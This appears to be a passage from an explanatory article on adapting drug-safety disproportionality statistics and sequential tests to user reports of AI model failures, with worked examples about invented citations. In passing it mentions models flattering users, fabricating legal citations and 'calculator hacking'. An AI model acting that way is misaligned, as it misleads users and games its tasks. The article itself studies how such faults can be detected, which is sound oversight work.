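|---|---|---|---|
| This model version | *a* = 40 | *b* = 360 | 400 |
| All other models | *c* = 480 | *d* = 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 520 | 9,480 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the shares in the two rows. Invented citations make up 40/400, or 10%, of the reports about this version and 480/9,600, or 5%, of the reports about other models. The PRR is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2.0.

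The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides by the number of other failures in each row instead of the row total, which gives (40/360) ÷ (480/9,120) = 2.11. The ROR and PRR are close whenever the failure makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. The British regulator uses the PRR and the Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Foundation uses the ROR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

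Either ratio could be high by luck, so analysts also calculate a range of plausible values. For the ROR, they work with its natural logarithm, which is 0.747 here. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that figure, is

√(1/40 + 1/360 + 1/480 + 1/9,120) = 0.173

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.747 and exponentiating both ends gives a 95% interval of 1.50 to 2.96. The term 1/40 makes up more than four-fifths of the sum under the root, so the precision depends mostly on the smallest cell. Another 10,000 reports about other models would hardly narrow the interval.

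The remaining measures start from an expected count. Of the 10,000 reports in the database, 520 (5.2%) are about invented citations. If these were equally common in the reports about every model, this version's 400 reports would include 400 × 0.052 = 20.8 of them. They actually include 40, which is 19.2 more than expected.

The chi-squared statistic helps the analyst judge whether a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the gap and divides it by the expected count. The four results add up to 19.5. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 100,000 tries. Some analysts apply Yates's correction, which shrinks each gap by half a report before squaring and lowers the total to 18.5.

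The information component (IC) expresses the same comparison on a scale of doublings. In the version with a small adjustment for low counts, it is

log₂((40 + 0.5) ÷ (20.8 + 0.5)) = 0.93

An IC of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many.

### Why small counts need shrinking

The 0.5 in that formula hardly affects a count of 40, but it matters a great deal when reports are few. In a large database, many pairs of model and failure have an expected count far below one, so a single report can produce an enormous ratio. All three cases below have 20 times as many reports as expected:

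| Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 to both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 18.3 | 4.2 |

Adding half a report to both counts is like starting with a little imaginary evidence that nothing unusual is happening. A single real report can only slightly outweigh this evidence, but with a hundred reports the imaginary evidence has little effect. This is a Bayesian approach, which combines a starting belief with the data.

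The statistician William DuMouchel developed a more elaborate version in the late 1990s, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker. It bases its starting assumption on how widely the ratio of observed to expected reports varies across all pairs of product and event in the database. If most pairs have ratios near 1 and very few exceed 10, a ratio of 20 based on one report is probably a fluke, and the method pulls the estimate most of the way back towards the typical value. As reports accumulate, the pair's own count gets more weight. The final estimate is the Empirical Bayes Geometric Mean (EBGM), and analysts usually look at the lower end of its 90% interval.

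A drug database contains many thousands of pairs that can be used to estimate what is typical. A database covering 20 model versions and ten types of failure would have only 200 pairs, so DuMouchel's starting belief would rest on much less evidence. The simpler adjustment in the IC might suit a reporting system for AI models better, at least in its first years.

Bayesian methods produce fewer false positives but may detect real problems later, according to *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, a study of two allergy drugs. This delay could matter more for AI because all copies of a model version share the same faults. One well-documented transcript can therefore be good evidence of a widespread problem, even though a single report barely raises the IC. Someone should read the most striking reports even if there are few of them.

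### Thresholds

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) sets out the thresholds that analysts most often use. The PRR thresholds come from a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans and two colleagues.

| Measure | Usual threshold | The example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 2.0, 19.5 and 40: just passes |
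| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports (some analysts require 5) | 1.50: passes |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | About 0.4: passes |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 | Almost certainly below 2: fails |

The example fails the last test because 40 is only 1.92 times 20.8, and the lower end of the interval would normally be below that. It barely passes the first test. With 39 reports of invented citations instead of 40, the PRR would be 1.95 and the pair would drop off the list, although the evidence would be almost the same.

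Analysts call a result that passes a threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish from a signal in the full sense. To judge whether it is also a full signal, a drug reviewer checks whether the label already lists the reaction and then reads the individual reports. A reviewer of the model would similarly check the system card and read the 40 transcripts. The transcripts might all describe the same legal database, or half of them might be complaints about real articles that the users couldn't find.

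Any threshold will also produce false alarms when analysts test many pairs. Suppose a system covers 1,000 pairs, from 50 model versions and 20 types of failure, and no version differs from the rest. Chance alone would put the lower end of the 95% interval above 1 for about 2.5% of the pairs, or 25 false alarms. Requiring a minimum number of reports would remove some of them. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a systematic review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with this problem. Retesting a pair each time a report arrives adds more false alarms and needs a separate correction.

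### Masking

News coverage of one model can hide a fault in another. Suppose a newspaper describes how a rival chatbot invented citations in a court case, and the story prompts 600 extra reports of invented citations from that chatbot, raising *c* from 480 to 1,080. Invented citations now make up 10.6% of the 10,200 reports about other models, and the PRR for the original version falls from 2.0 to 0.94. That version still invents citations as often as before, and its users have sent the same 40 reports, but it now looks slightly better than average.

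Drug safety researchers also call this kind of masking "competition bias". If analysts suspect it, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation without any reports about the product responsible. Suppose the rival had 2,000 reports before the story, 100 of them about invented citations. Removing all of its reports, old and new, leaves 7,600 reports about the remaining models, of which 380 (5%) are about invented citations, so the PRR returns to 2.0. The analyst has to know which product to remove, which is easy after a front-page story but much harder if the extra reports came from a discussion in a private forum. Calculating the ratio monthly would help, because a sudden fall in the ratio with no change in the model's own reports suggests masking.

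Many reports about one fault can also hide the same model's other faults. Suppose users of the original version send 400 extra reports of flattery. Its total rises to 800, the 40 reports of invented citations fall from 10% of the total to 5%, and the PRR drops to 1.0. If a reporting system had existed for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, complaints about flattery might have made every other fault in that version look unusually rare.

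Measures based on expected counts work less well for dominant products, because a product's own reports help set its expected count. If one chatbot accounts for 6,000 of 10,000 reports, and invented citations make up 10% of its reports and 5% of all others, the PRR is 2.0, but the observed count of 600 is only 1.25 times the expected count of 480. Even if no other model had any reports of invented citations, that ratio could not exceed 1.67. A product with more than half of all reports can never have twice as many reports of a failure as expected. Few drugs come near that share of a national database, but a popular chatbot easily could, and the PRR or the ROR would be a better choice for it.

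Duplicate reports can inflate the ratios. If 20 of the 40 reports were duplicates, removing them would lower the PRR from 2.0 to 1.05. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million records from the FDA's database and removed 3.4 million duplicates before calculating anything.

### Choosing what to compare

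The PRR of 2.0 comes from comparing the version with all other models. Comparing it with its predecessor could give a different result. If 60 of the predecessor's 600 reports were about invented citations, the share was already 10% and the PRR is 1.0. Together, the two results would suggest that the company's models are unusually prone to inventing citations, and that the latest update probably didn't cause the problem. An investigator would then look at what the two versions have in common, such as their training data or search tool, before looking at what changed.

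When two versions of a model are compared, fixing one fault makes the others look worse. Suppose that a new version gets as much use as the old one and invents citations just as often, but makes only half as many other errors. Its reports fall from 400 to 220, while the number about invented citations stays at 40, so their share rises from 10% to 18%. The ROR against the old version is 2.0, with a 95% interval of 1.25 to 3.21, which passes the usual threshold for a signal even though the rate of invented citations hasn't changed. The PRR is 1.8, just short of its threshold. Anyone comparing versions should look at the counts as well as the ratio. Here the steady count of 40 would show that the problem hadn't grown, provided that use and reporting habits were similar.

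Analysts also have to choose which reports count as "other failures". If the same form accepts complaints about slow loading, those complaints enter the denominator. Suppose 200 of the 360 other reports about this version and 1,600 of the 9,120 about other models described such technical faults. Without them, invented citations make up 20% of reports about this version and 6% of reports about other models, and the PRR is 3.3 instead of 2.0. A developer could also lower its ratios, deliberately or not, by making trivial complaints easier to send. It would be sensible for an honesty monitor to leave technical faults out of the table and to set that rule before seeing the results.

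Comparing a product only with similar products can hide a signal. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that may damage the heart. Heart problems make up an unusually high share of its reports compared with all drugs, but a normal share compared with other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. Similarly, a legal research assistant that invents cases might look normal beside other legal research assistants if they all do the same. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons to check for a particular bias. That order would suit AI models too, since the people running a reporting system can't know in advance which faults the whole industry shares.

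None of these comparisons can detect a model that is worse than its competitors by the same factor in every category. Suppose a new model gets as much use as the version in the example but fails ten times as often as its average competitor in every category. It might generate 4,000 reports, of which 200 are about invented citations. That is 5%, the same as for other models, so the PRR is 1.0 for invented citations. It is also 1.0 for every other failure, because multiplying all of a model's failure rates by ten doesn't change their proportions. The total of 4,000 reports would look alarming, but the analyst would need to know the exposure to tell a bad model from a popular one. Only sampling the model's real output can provide the missing failure rates.

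### Who uses the model

Exposure cancels out only if users give both models the same chances to fail in each way. Lawyers, for example, ask for citations more often than most people do, which gives a model more chances to invent one. A model that is popular with lawyers will get more reports of invented citations even if it handles legal research no worse than its rivals.

Splitting the reports by the user's profession could reveal this. The table divides the original 10,000 reports between lawyers and everyone else, again with made-up figures:

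| Reporters | This version: invented citations / all reports | Other models: invented citations / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 30 / 150 (20%) | 120 / 600 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Everyone else | 10 / 250 (4%) | 360 / 9,000 (4%) | 1.0 |
| All | 40 / 400 (10%) | 480 / 9,600 (5%) | 2.0 |

Within each group, invented citations make up the same share of reports about this version as of reports about other models. The overall PRR is 2.0 because lawyers wrote 38% of the reports about this version and only 6% of those about the others.

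Doctors' prescribing choices create the same problem in drug safety, where researchers call it confounding by indication. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, so reports can link diabetes drugs to pancreatitis whether or not the drugs cause it. A related bias arises when doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients. People may likewise save their hardest tasks for the newest model, so its reports would include failures on tasks that older models were never given.

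Analysts can also blame the wrong product when two are used together. Cutroneo and colleagues mention ACE inhibitors, which are blood pressure drugs. Doctors often prescribe them alongside diabetes drugs that can lower blood sugar too far, and the ACE inhibitors may then appear to be the cause. If a company sells a model mostly in a package with one faulty search tool, analysts could similarly attribute the tool's errors to the model. Separating reports by search tool would help, but only if the reports record which tool the model used.

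Analysts can account for differences between groups by stratification, which means making the comparison within each group and combining the results into one adjusted figure. They can also use subgrouping, which keeps the results separate and flags a problem that appears in any group. PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety methods, found that subgrouping by age and country performed better than stratification, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. This is probably because an average can hide a problem confined to one group. If a model invented citations only to German law, a separate calculation for German users could show it clearly, while an adjusted figure for all countries might barely change.

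Both methods solve only part of the problem. A chatbot's report form may not ask for the user's profession, and people who value their privacy may decline to give it. Finer groups also contain fewer reports. Dividing the 40 reports among ten professions and five types of task would leave an average of less than one per group. Grouping reports by task might be better than by profession, because the transcript shows whether the user asked for legal references, and the model's opportunity to fail comes from the task.

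### How well the methods perform in drug safety

The physician and epidemiologist Bruno Stricker published the first comparison of this kind in 1992, examining whether the antibiotic cefaclor was linked to serum sickness, an immune reaction. Researchers have since tested the methods mainly by checking whether they detect well-established reactions.

In the first large test of the PRR, Evans and his colleagues applied it to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 results above their thresholds. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. An analyst following up every result would have spent most of the time on reactions that doctors already knew about, but the method had clearly found real reactions.

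PROTECT later ran a much broader comparison, testing 15 algorithms, based on five statistics, on 220 products in seven databases run by companies and by national and international bodies. No algorithm was best everywhere. The threshold strongly affected how many known reactions an algorithm found and how many false alarms it raised, but the choice of statistic made little difference to the achievable balance between the two. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes that analysts can pick whichever statistic is easiest to use and interpret. They should set the threshold according to how early they want to detect problems and how many results they have time to investigate. An AI reporting system could therefore start with the PRR, which anyone can check with a calculator, and put its effort into coding the reports consistently.

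Statistical screening can also be faster than human review. On French data, an automated Bayesian method found 87% of a reference set of signals with more than three reports. On average, it found them 15.8 months before the national drug safety committee began to investigate.

These tests probably make the methods look better than they are in daily use. Once doctors know that a drug causes a reaction, they recognise it more easily and report it differently, so a method that finds known reactions may do less well on new ones. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* makes this point and adds that few reference sets record when each problem emerged. A fair test would use only the reports available before anyone knew that the drug caused the reaction.

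Performance also depends on the type of harm. Reports are best at revealing rare events that usually have a drug as their cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. They are much worse for heart attacks and cancers, which are common without any drug, and Cutroneo and colleagues recommend studying those in health care records. Calculator hacking might be the AI equivalent of torsade de pointes, because few people would attribute such a peculiar fault to anything except the model. Plain factual errors are more like heart attacks, since every model makes them and a small increase would go unnoticed.

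A larger ratio does not reliably indicate a larger risk. Several studies compared disproportionality results with risks estimated from clinical trials and population studies, and Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak. Even these correlations held only for certain objective, predictable reactions unrelated to the patient's disease. A model with a PRR of 4 for invented citations does not necessarily invent more of them than a model with a PRR of 2.

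Measuring how well report-count comparisons detect faults in AI models requires a list of confirmed faults. Developers have published some of the material, including OpenAI's descriptions of the flattery in GPT-4o and the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which identify the versions involved. With a few dozen faults like these, and the user reports from the weeks before each discovery, researchers could check how many a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have flagged and how early.

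### What the READUS-PV guideline warns against

Public databases and simple formulas have made disproportionality studies easy to produce. The number published each year rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021, according to *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). Many are poor, and critics have named the habit of publishing them "pharmacovigilance syndrome". A companion article, *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), cites research in which over 75% of published analyses left out information needed to understand or repeat them, such as the threshold or the comparison group. More than 66% exaggerated their findings, for example by claiming that a drug caused a reaction or by calculating how common the reaction was.

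Exaggeration can needlessly frighten doctors and patients. Fusaroli and colleagues cite an alarm about pancreatitis in people taking GLP-1 receptor agonists, which treat diabetes and are now also popular for weight loss. Regulators, on the other hand, may see hundreds of weak studies and stop paying attention to any of them.

In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on READUS-PV, a guideline for publishing such analyses. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents its 14 items, which contain 32 recommendations. Authors should name the database, explain how they removed duplicates, justify any grouping of drugs or events, and state the measure and threshold they used. They should also say that a disproportionality analysis alone can't prove causation or measure how often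 a reaction occurs. According to the companion explanation, they should include the figures in the two-by-two table and the expected count, so that readers can redo the calculation.

Several of its warnings would apply almost unchanged to AI. An analyst should not use the ratios to rank models by honesty, because a model's ratio depends on who uses the model and what else the model gets wrong. A result below the threshold is not evidence that a model is safe, since masking or under-reporting could have produced it. A ratio well below 1 also does not show that a model is especially good at avoiding a failure. Companies would be tempted to advertise the absence of a signal, and a published table would make it easier for outsiders to challenge such claims.

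READUS-PV covers how researchers describe their work and does not tell them how to do it well. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 critique, calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative because nobody had yet tested it on real analyses. The criticism is fair, since a researcher could complete the checklist honestly and still choose a comparison that produces the desired answer, though readers would at least be able to see that choice.

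### Uses on AI failure reports

No published study appears to have applied disproportionality analysis to reports of AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis "nascent" in their July 2026 survey of AI incident governance. They mention that reports could show whether models without certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm, but only as a possible future use.

The main obstacle is probably the data, since the calculation takes minutes. The table needs reports about several models, coded into several types of failure, and each report must identify the model. Charlotin's database of court decisions often lacks the model's name, and the feedback on Abridge's scribe concerned only one product. Cutroneo and colleagues note that drug safety analysts have used the method on databases with as few as 500 reports, so a database of reports about AI models would not need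 to be very large.

A developer could probably start sooner than anyone else, by comparing the report counts for each new release with those for its earlier releases. But it would need reports about other companies' models to discover that all of its models have a fault that its competitors have avoided.

The closest published method for AI is Dai and colleagues' statistical test for groups of people who appear unusually often in the reports.

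## Testing for a signal each time a report arrives

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only for a single check planned in advance. Because reports arrive every day, an analyst who wants to catch a faulty model early may repeat the test each morning and raise the alarm on the first day the result passes the threshold. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance rises above 5%.

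*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) includes a simulation of this problem in which imaginary survey respondents chose between pairs of political candidates at random, so nothing about the candidates made any difference. An ordinary test, repeated after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, still found an effect of the candidate's region at some point in about 35% of the simulations. A false alarm would have been almost certain if each of those 241 checks had used fresh data, but each check reused the earlier answers, so neighbouring checks mostly agreed. The chance of a false alarm rises towards 100% when testing has no end date (*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, 2016), so an analyst who kept testing would eventually find a signal against any model.

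Sequential tests avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, so that the 5% limit covers all the checks together. In the same simulation, a sequential test kept false alarms below 5%. But it misses some weak effects. In a real survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary methods detected 24 of 27 possible effects and the sequential method detected 20.

### Weekly checks on vaccines

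The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health care organisations that share records with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has used sequential tests since 2005. Early on, the tests linked a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to seizures in young children, and doctors went back to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the original sequential test in the 1940s. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the data: that the risk is normal, or that it is higher by a factor chosen in advance. If analysts choose the wrong factor, they may detect a problem late or miss it. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and others developed for vaccines, instead uses whichever higher risk fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous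 Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If *c* is the number of events so far and *m* is the number expected at normal risk, then whenever *c* is larger than *m*,

score = (*m* − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/*m*)

Analysts declare a signal when the score reaches a critical value set in advance. If they plan to stop when the expected number of events reaches 20, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the critical value is 3.63. Suppose they expect four seizures by a certain week. Ten seizures would give a score of only 3.16, so they would need 11, which give 4.13, to declare a signal. A single ordinary test would have signalled at nine, so testing every week raises the threshold by two seizures.

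In its basic form, the test can signal after one event if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring a minimum number of events improves the test. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, requiring at least three events raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% with the same stopping point, and the average signal comes slightly sooner. This works because ruling out very early signals lets analysts set a lower critical value for later ones. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six events.

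*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025), a review by Pfizer researchers, found 18 studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring on vaccines and none that used it on other medicines. One reason the researchers give is that people receive a vaccine at a single moment and most of the relevant reactions soon follow, whereas people may take a drug for years. A chatbot's answer is more like a vaccine in this respect, because any unsupported claim is there as soon as the answer appears.

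Sequential tests control only false alarms due to chance. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase didn't last. Gandhi and colleagues warn that the first people to get a vaccine tend to be at higher risk, and that media attention can distort early results. The expected number of events can also be wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's methods on an old whooping cough vaccine that earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its replacement. The trial linked the old vaccine to fewer seizures, probably because the recording of seizures had improved over the years.

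A reporting system for AI models has no health records to estimate the expected number of reports from. Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht avoid this problem by comparing shares instead of counts.

### A running score

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues test whether a group makes up too large a share of the reports about a system. The group can be defined by age, sex, or the batch of a medicine people received. By extension, it could be everyone who used a particular model version.

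The analyst must know μ, the group's share of all use, and choose β, the degree of over-representation that would matter. For example, if one version provides 20% of a chatbot's answers and β is 1.5, the version's permitted share of the reports is βμ, or 30%. The test measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the version's true share is 30% or less.

Each version has a score that starts at zero. Every report that arrives, about any version, adds

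ln(1 + λ(*x* − βμ))

to that score, where *x* is 1 if the report is about this version and 0 if it isn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far a single report can move the score. If λ is 0.4, a report about this version adds ln(1 + 0.4 × 0.7), or 0.247, and a report about any other version adds ln(1 − 0.4 × 0.3), or −0.128. The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches

ln(number of groups ÷ α)

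where α is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group.

The method can be understood as a series of bets by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the version is over-represented. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(*x* − βμ), and the score is the logarithm of the total. If the version's true share of reports is 30% or less, the average multiplier is 1 or less, so the game is fair at best. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $200, and does so with probability *P*. The average final amount is at least 200 × *P*, but it can't exceed the starting $1, so *P* is at most 1/200. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game runs, so the analyst can check the score after every report without further correction.

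With ten versions and an α of 0.05, the alarm sounds at $200 (10 ÷ 0.05). Each version has at most a 0.5% chance of ever causing a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm among the ten is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds for any λ the analyst sets before seeing the next report. With a large λ, the analyst wins money quickly if a version is badly over-represented but loses it quickly if the excess is small. Dai and colleagues therefore adjust λ after each report, according to how well earlier bets would have done.

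### From reports to failures

An alarm shows that a version is over-represented in the reports. This may be because it fails more often, or only because its users complain more. To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of real failures. This ratio resembles the share of failures that people report, but it can exceed 1 because it includes mistaken reports.

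Write *R* for a report, *Y* for a real failure and *G* for the group. The ratio for everyone is ρ = P(*R*)/P(*Y*), and the ratio for the group is ρ_G = P(*R*|*G*)/P(*Y*|*G*). The quantity of interest is the relative risk, P(*Y*|*G*)/P(*Y*), or how many times as often failures happen in the group as on average. Rearranging the two definitions gives P(*Y*|*G*) = P(*R*|*G*)/ρ_G and P(*Y*) = P(*R*)/ρ. Dividing one by the other,

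relative risk = [P(*R*|*G*)/P(*R*)] × [ρ/ρ_G]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals P(*G*|*R*)/P(*G*), the group's share of reports divided by its share of use. If the alarm is correct, this is at least β. Now assume that the group reports at most *b* times as readily as average, so that ρ_G is at most *b* × ρ. The second bracket is then at least 1/*b*, and therefore

relative risk ≥ β/*b*

For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75 and reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, failures are at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as common in that group as on average.

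The method's weakness is that nobody can determine *b* from the reports alone. If a new version's users are enthusiasts who report problems twice as readily as other people, an alarm at β = 1.5 shows only that the relative risk is at least 0.75, which is no evidence of a fault. An analyst who wants to detect a relative risk of 1.2, and thinks *b* could be as high as 1.5, should set β to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8.

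Unlike the proportional reporting ratio, the test can still detect a version that is worse by the same factor in every category, because such a version gets more reports than its share of use would predict.

### Myocarditis and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports to VAERS, the American vaccine database, of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided the reports into 29 groups by age and sex, replayed them in the order they arrived, and took each group's share of vaccinations from government figures. They set α to 0.1, and they set β to 2 because some groups might report more readily than others.

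They also tested two simpler methods that count a group's reports and compare the total with the permitted number plus a safety margin. The finite-sample version has a margin wide enough to guarantee the limit on false alarms with any number of reports. The asymptotic version has a narrower margin, and its guarantee is only approximate until many reports have arrived, so the researchers did not let it raise an alarm before the 25th report.

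| Method | Men aged 18 to 29 flagged | Boys aged 12 to 17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic count | After 34 reports (February 22, 2021) | After 256 reports (May 10) |
| Betting score | After 61 reports (March 23) | After 241 reports (May 8) |
| Finite-sample count | After 69 reports (March 28) | After 530 reports (May 30) |

The alarms for boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May 10. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. By the 100th report, the asymptotic count had raised an alarm in all 100 orders, the betting score in about 80 and the finite-sample count in about 20.

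All three methods identified the right group before published studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that case reports published in early 2021 could have led an analyst at the time to choose it. That is plausible, although an analyst in February 2021 would have had many other reactions to consider, and testing all of them would have required a higher threshold.

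The second experiment used data on 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so they simulated them. In some runs the applicants with the healthiest finances were the most likely to complain, and in others they were the least likely. The researchers tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

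Raising the threshold β can greatly delay an alarm. When applicants with healthy finances complained most, the betting score took 638 reports on average to raise an alarm at β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 at β = 1.8. The finite-sample count never raised an alarm at β = 1.8 in 100 runs of 40,000 reports each. The asymptotic count was much faster but less reliable. In one setting, where people with the worst finances complained most, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05, compared with 1.71 for the betting score. Dai and colleagues prefer the betting score and recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the guarantee.

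### Ten versions of a chatbot

No one appears to have published a trial of this test on reports about model versions, but the arithmetic shows roughly how many reports it would need. Return to the version with 20% of the use, one of ten that the analyst monitors, and suppose that it attracts 40% of the reports. With β at 1.5, α at 0.05 and λ fixed at 0.4, the average change in its score per report is

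0.4 × 0.247 − 0.6 × 0.128 = 0.0220

The alarm threshold is ln(10/0.05) = ln 200 = 5.30. Dividing this by 0.0220 gives an average of about 240 reports before the alarm, of which about 96 would concern the faulty version. The standard deviation is about 130 reports, so the alarm could easily come after 120 reports or after 400. At 20 reports a day, the average wait would be 12 days.

The wait depends heavily on how far the version's share of reports exceeds the permitted 30%:

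| Share of reports | Average change in score | Reports needed with λ = 0.4 | Reports needed with the best fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0595 | 90 | 60 |
| 40% | 0.0220 | 240 | 235 |
| 35% | 0.0033 | 1,600 | 920 |
| 33% | −0.0042 | Usually no alarm | 2,500 |

Halving the excess over 30%, from ten percentage points to five, roughly quadruples the number of reports needed, even with the best λ. In the last row, a λ of 0.4 is too aggressive for such a small excess, and the gambler tends to go broke even though the true share is above 30%. The best λ depends on the version's true share of reports, which the analyst doesn't know, so Dai and colleagues adjust λ as reports arrive.

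Versions with little use are also hard to test. If a version has 2% of the use and 4% of the reports, its over-representation is the same as before, but the test needs about 3,500 reports instead of 240. The developer may well have replaced the version by then. Monitoring more versions has a much smaller effect. Going from ten to 100 raises the threshold from 5.30 to 7.60, which adds about 100 reports to the average wait.

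### Bursts, late corrections and unknown usage

The guarantee requires that, as long as the version is not over-represented, each new report has at most a 30% chance of being about it, whatever came before. Real reports arrive in bursts, which can break this condition. With λ at 0.4, 22 consecutive reports about one version are enough to raise an alarm from a score of zero, and one popular screenshot could prompt that many in an hour. Dai and colleagues, who propose a system for collecting individual reports, also mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. A burst of reports about other versions has the opposite effect. A hundred of them would lower the faulty version's score by 12.8, and it would take about 580 ordinary reports to recover.

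*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) recorded a real burst of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over three years. Many complained about losing the older GPT-4o. An analyst could reduce the effect of bursts by counting each fault at most once a day, however many people report it. But this would slow the test, and someone would have to decide which reports describe the same fault.

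Later corrections also cause problems, because sequential tests assume that data already used in a test will not change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". If an analyst discovers that 30 reports about a version were duplicates, removing them lowers its score by 7.4, which is more than the score needed to trigger an alarm. Some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for complete records, according to Gandhi and colleagues. That is a long time in the life of a model version, so a reporting system for AI would do better to remove duplicates automatically before scoring.

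A version can also get worse after months of good behaviour, for instance if the developer edits its standing instructions. If λ stays at 0.4, the score of a version with 20% of the use and 20% of the reports falls by 0.053 per report, reaching about −26 after 500 reports. If the version's share of reports then rises to 40%, the score would need about 1,200 more reports to return to zero. The analyst can restart the test after each known change, but has to divide α among the restarts. A control chart may work better for unannounced changes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts for hospital AI. One type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up deviations from normal performance and usually resets to zero instead of going negative, so past success can't hide a new decline. This chart limits how often false alarms occur,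 whereas the betting score limits the chance of ever having one.

The most serious obstacle for outsiders is that only the developer knows each version's share of use. Suppose an outside body estimates a version's share at 20% when it is 35%. If the version is no worse than the others, it will attract about 35% of the reports, and the test will wrongly flag it after about 1,600 reports. Collecting more reports makes this false alarm more likely. A new version's share can also rise from almost nothing to most of the use within days of release. The betting score can account for this if the analyst enters the current share each day. A developer could publish daily shares for its own versions without revealing its total traffic, so these might be easier to obtain than full usage figures. Comparing different companies' models would still require the totals.

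### Failures that have no category

For each of these tests, someone must decide in advance what to count. If the form offers only "invented source", "false statement" and "other", a new kind of failure will be filed under "other", where the tests can't distinguish it from the rest. Clustering, in which software groups texts with similar content, partly solves this problem. The study of doctors' feedback on an AI scribe used clustering, but only after all the comments had been collected.

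Dai, Garcia and colleagues designed a method called PuLSE that tests for signals continuously as reports arrive, and tried it on posts to r/ChatGPT. Their software first converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text with a few features from a fixed set, then learns 64 recurring features from the posts. A language model names each feature, for example "emotional support or therapy". The software then runs two kinds of sequential test. One checks whether the features still describe new posts adequately. If they don't, the software learns a new set from all the posts so far, which happened three times between March 2023 and November 2025. The other checks whether a chosen feature has become at least 5% more common than it used to be.

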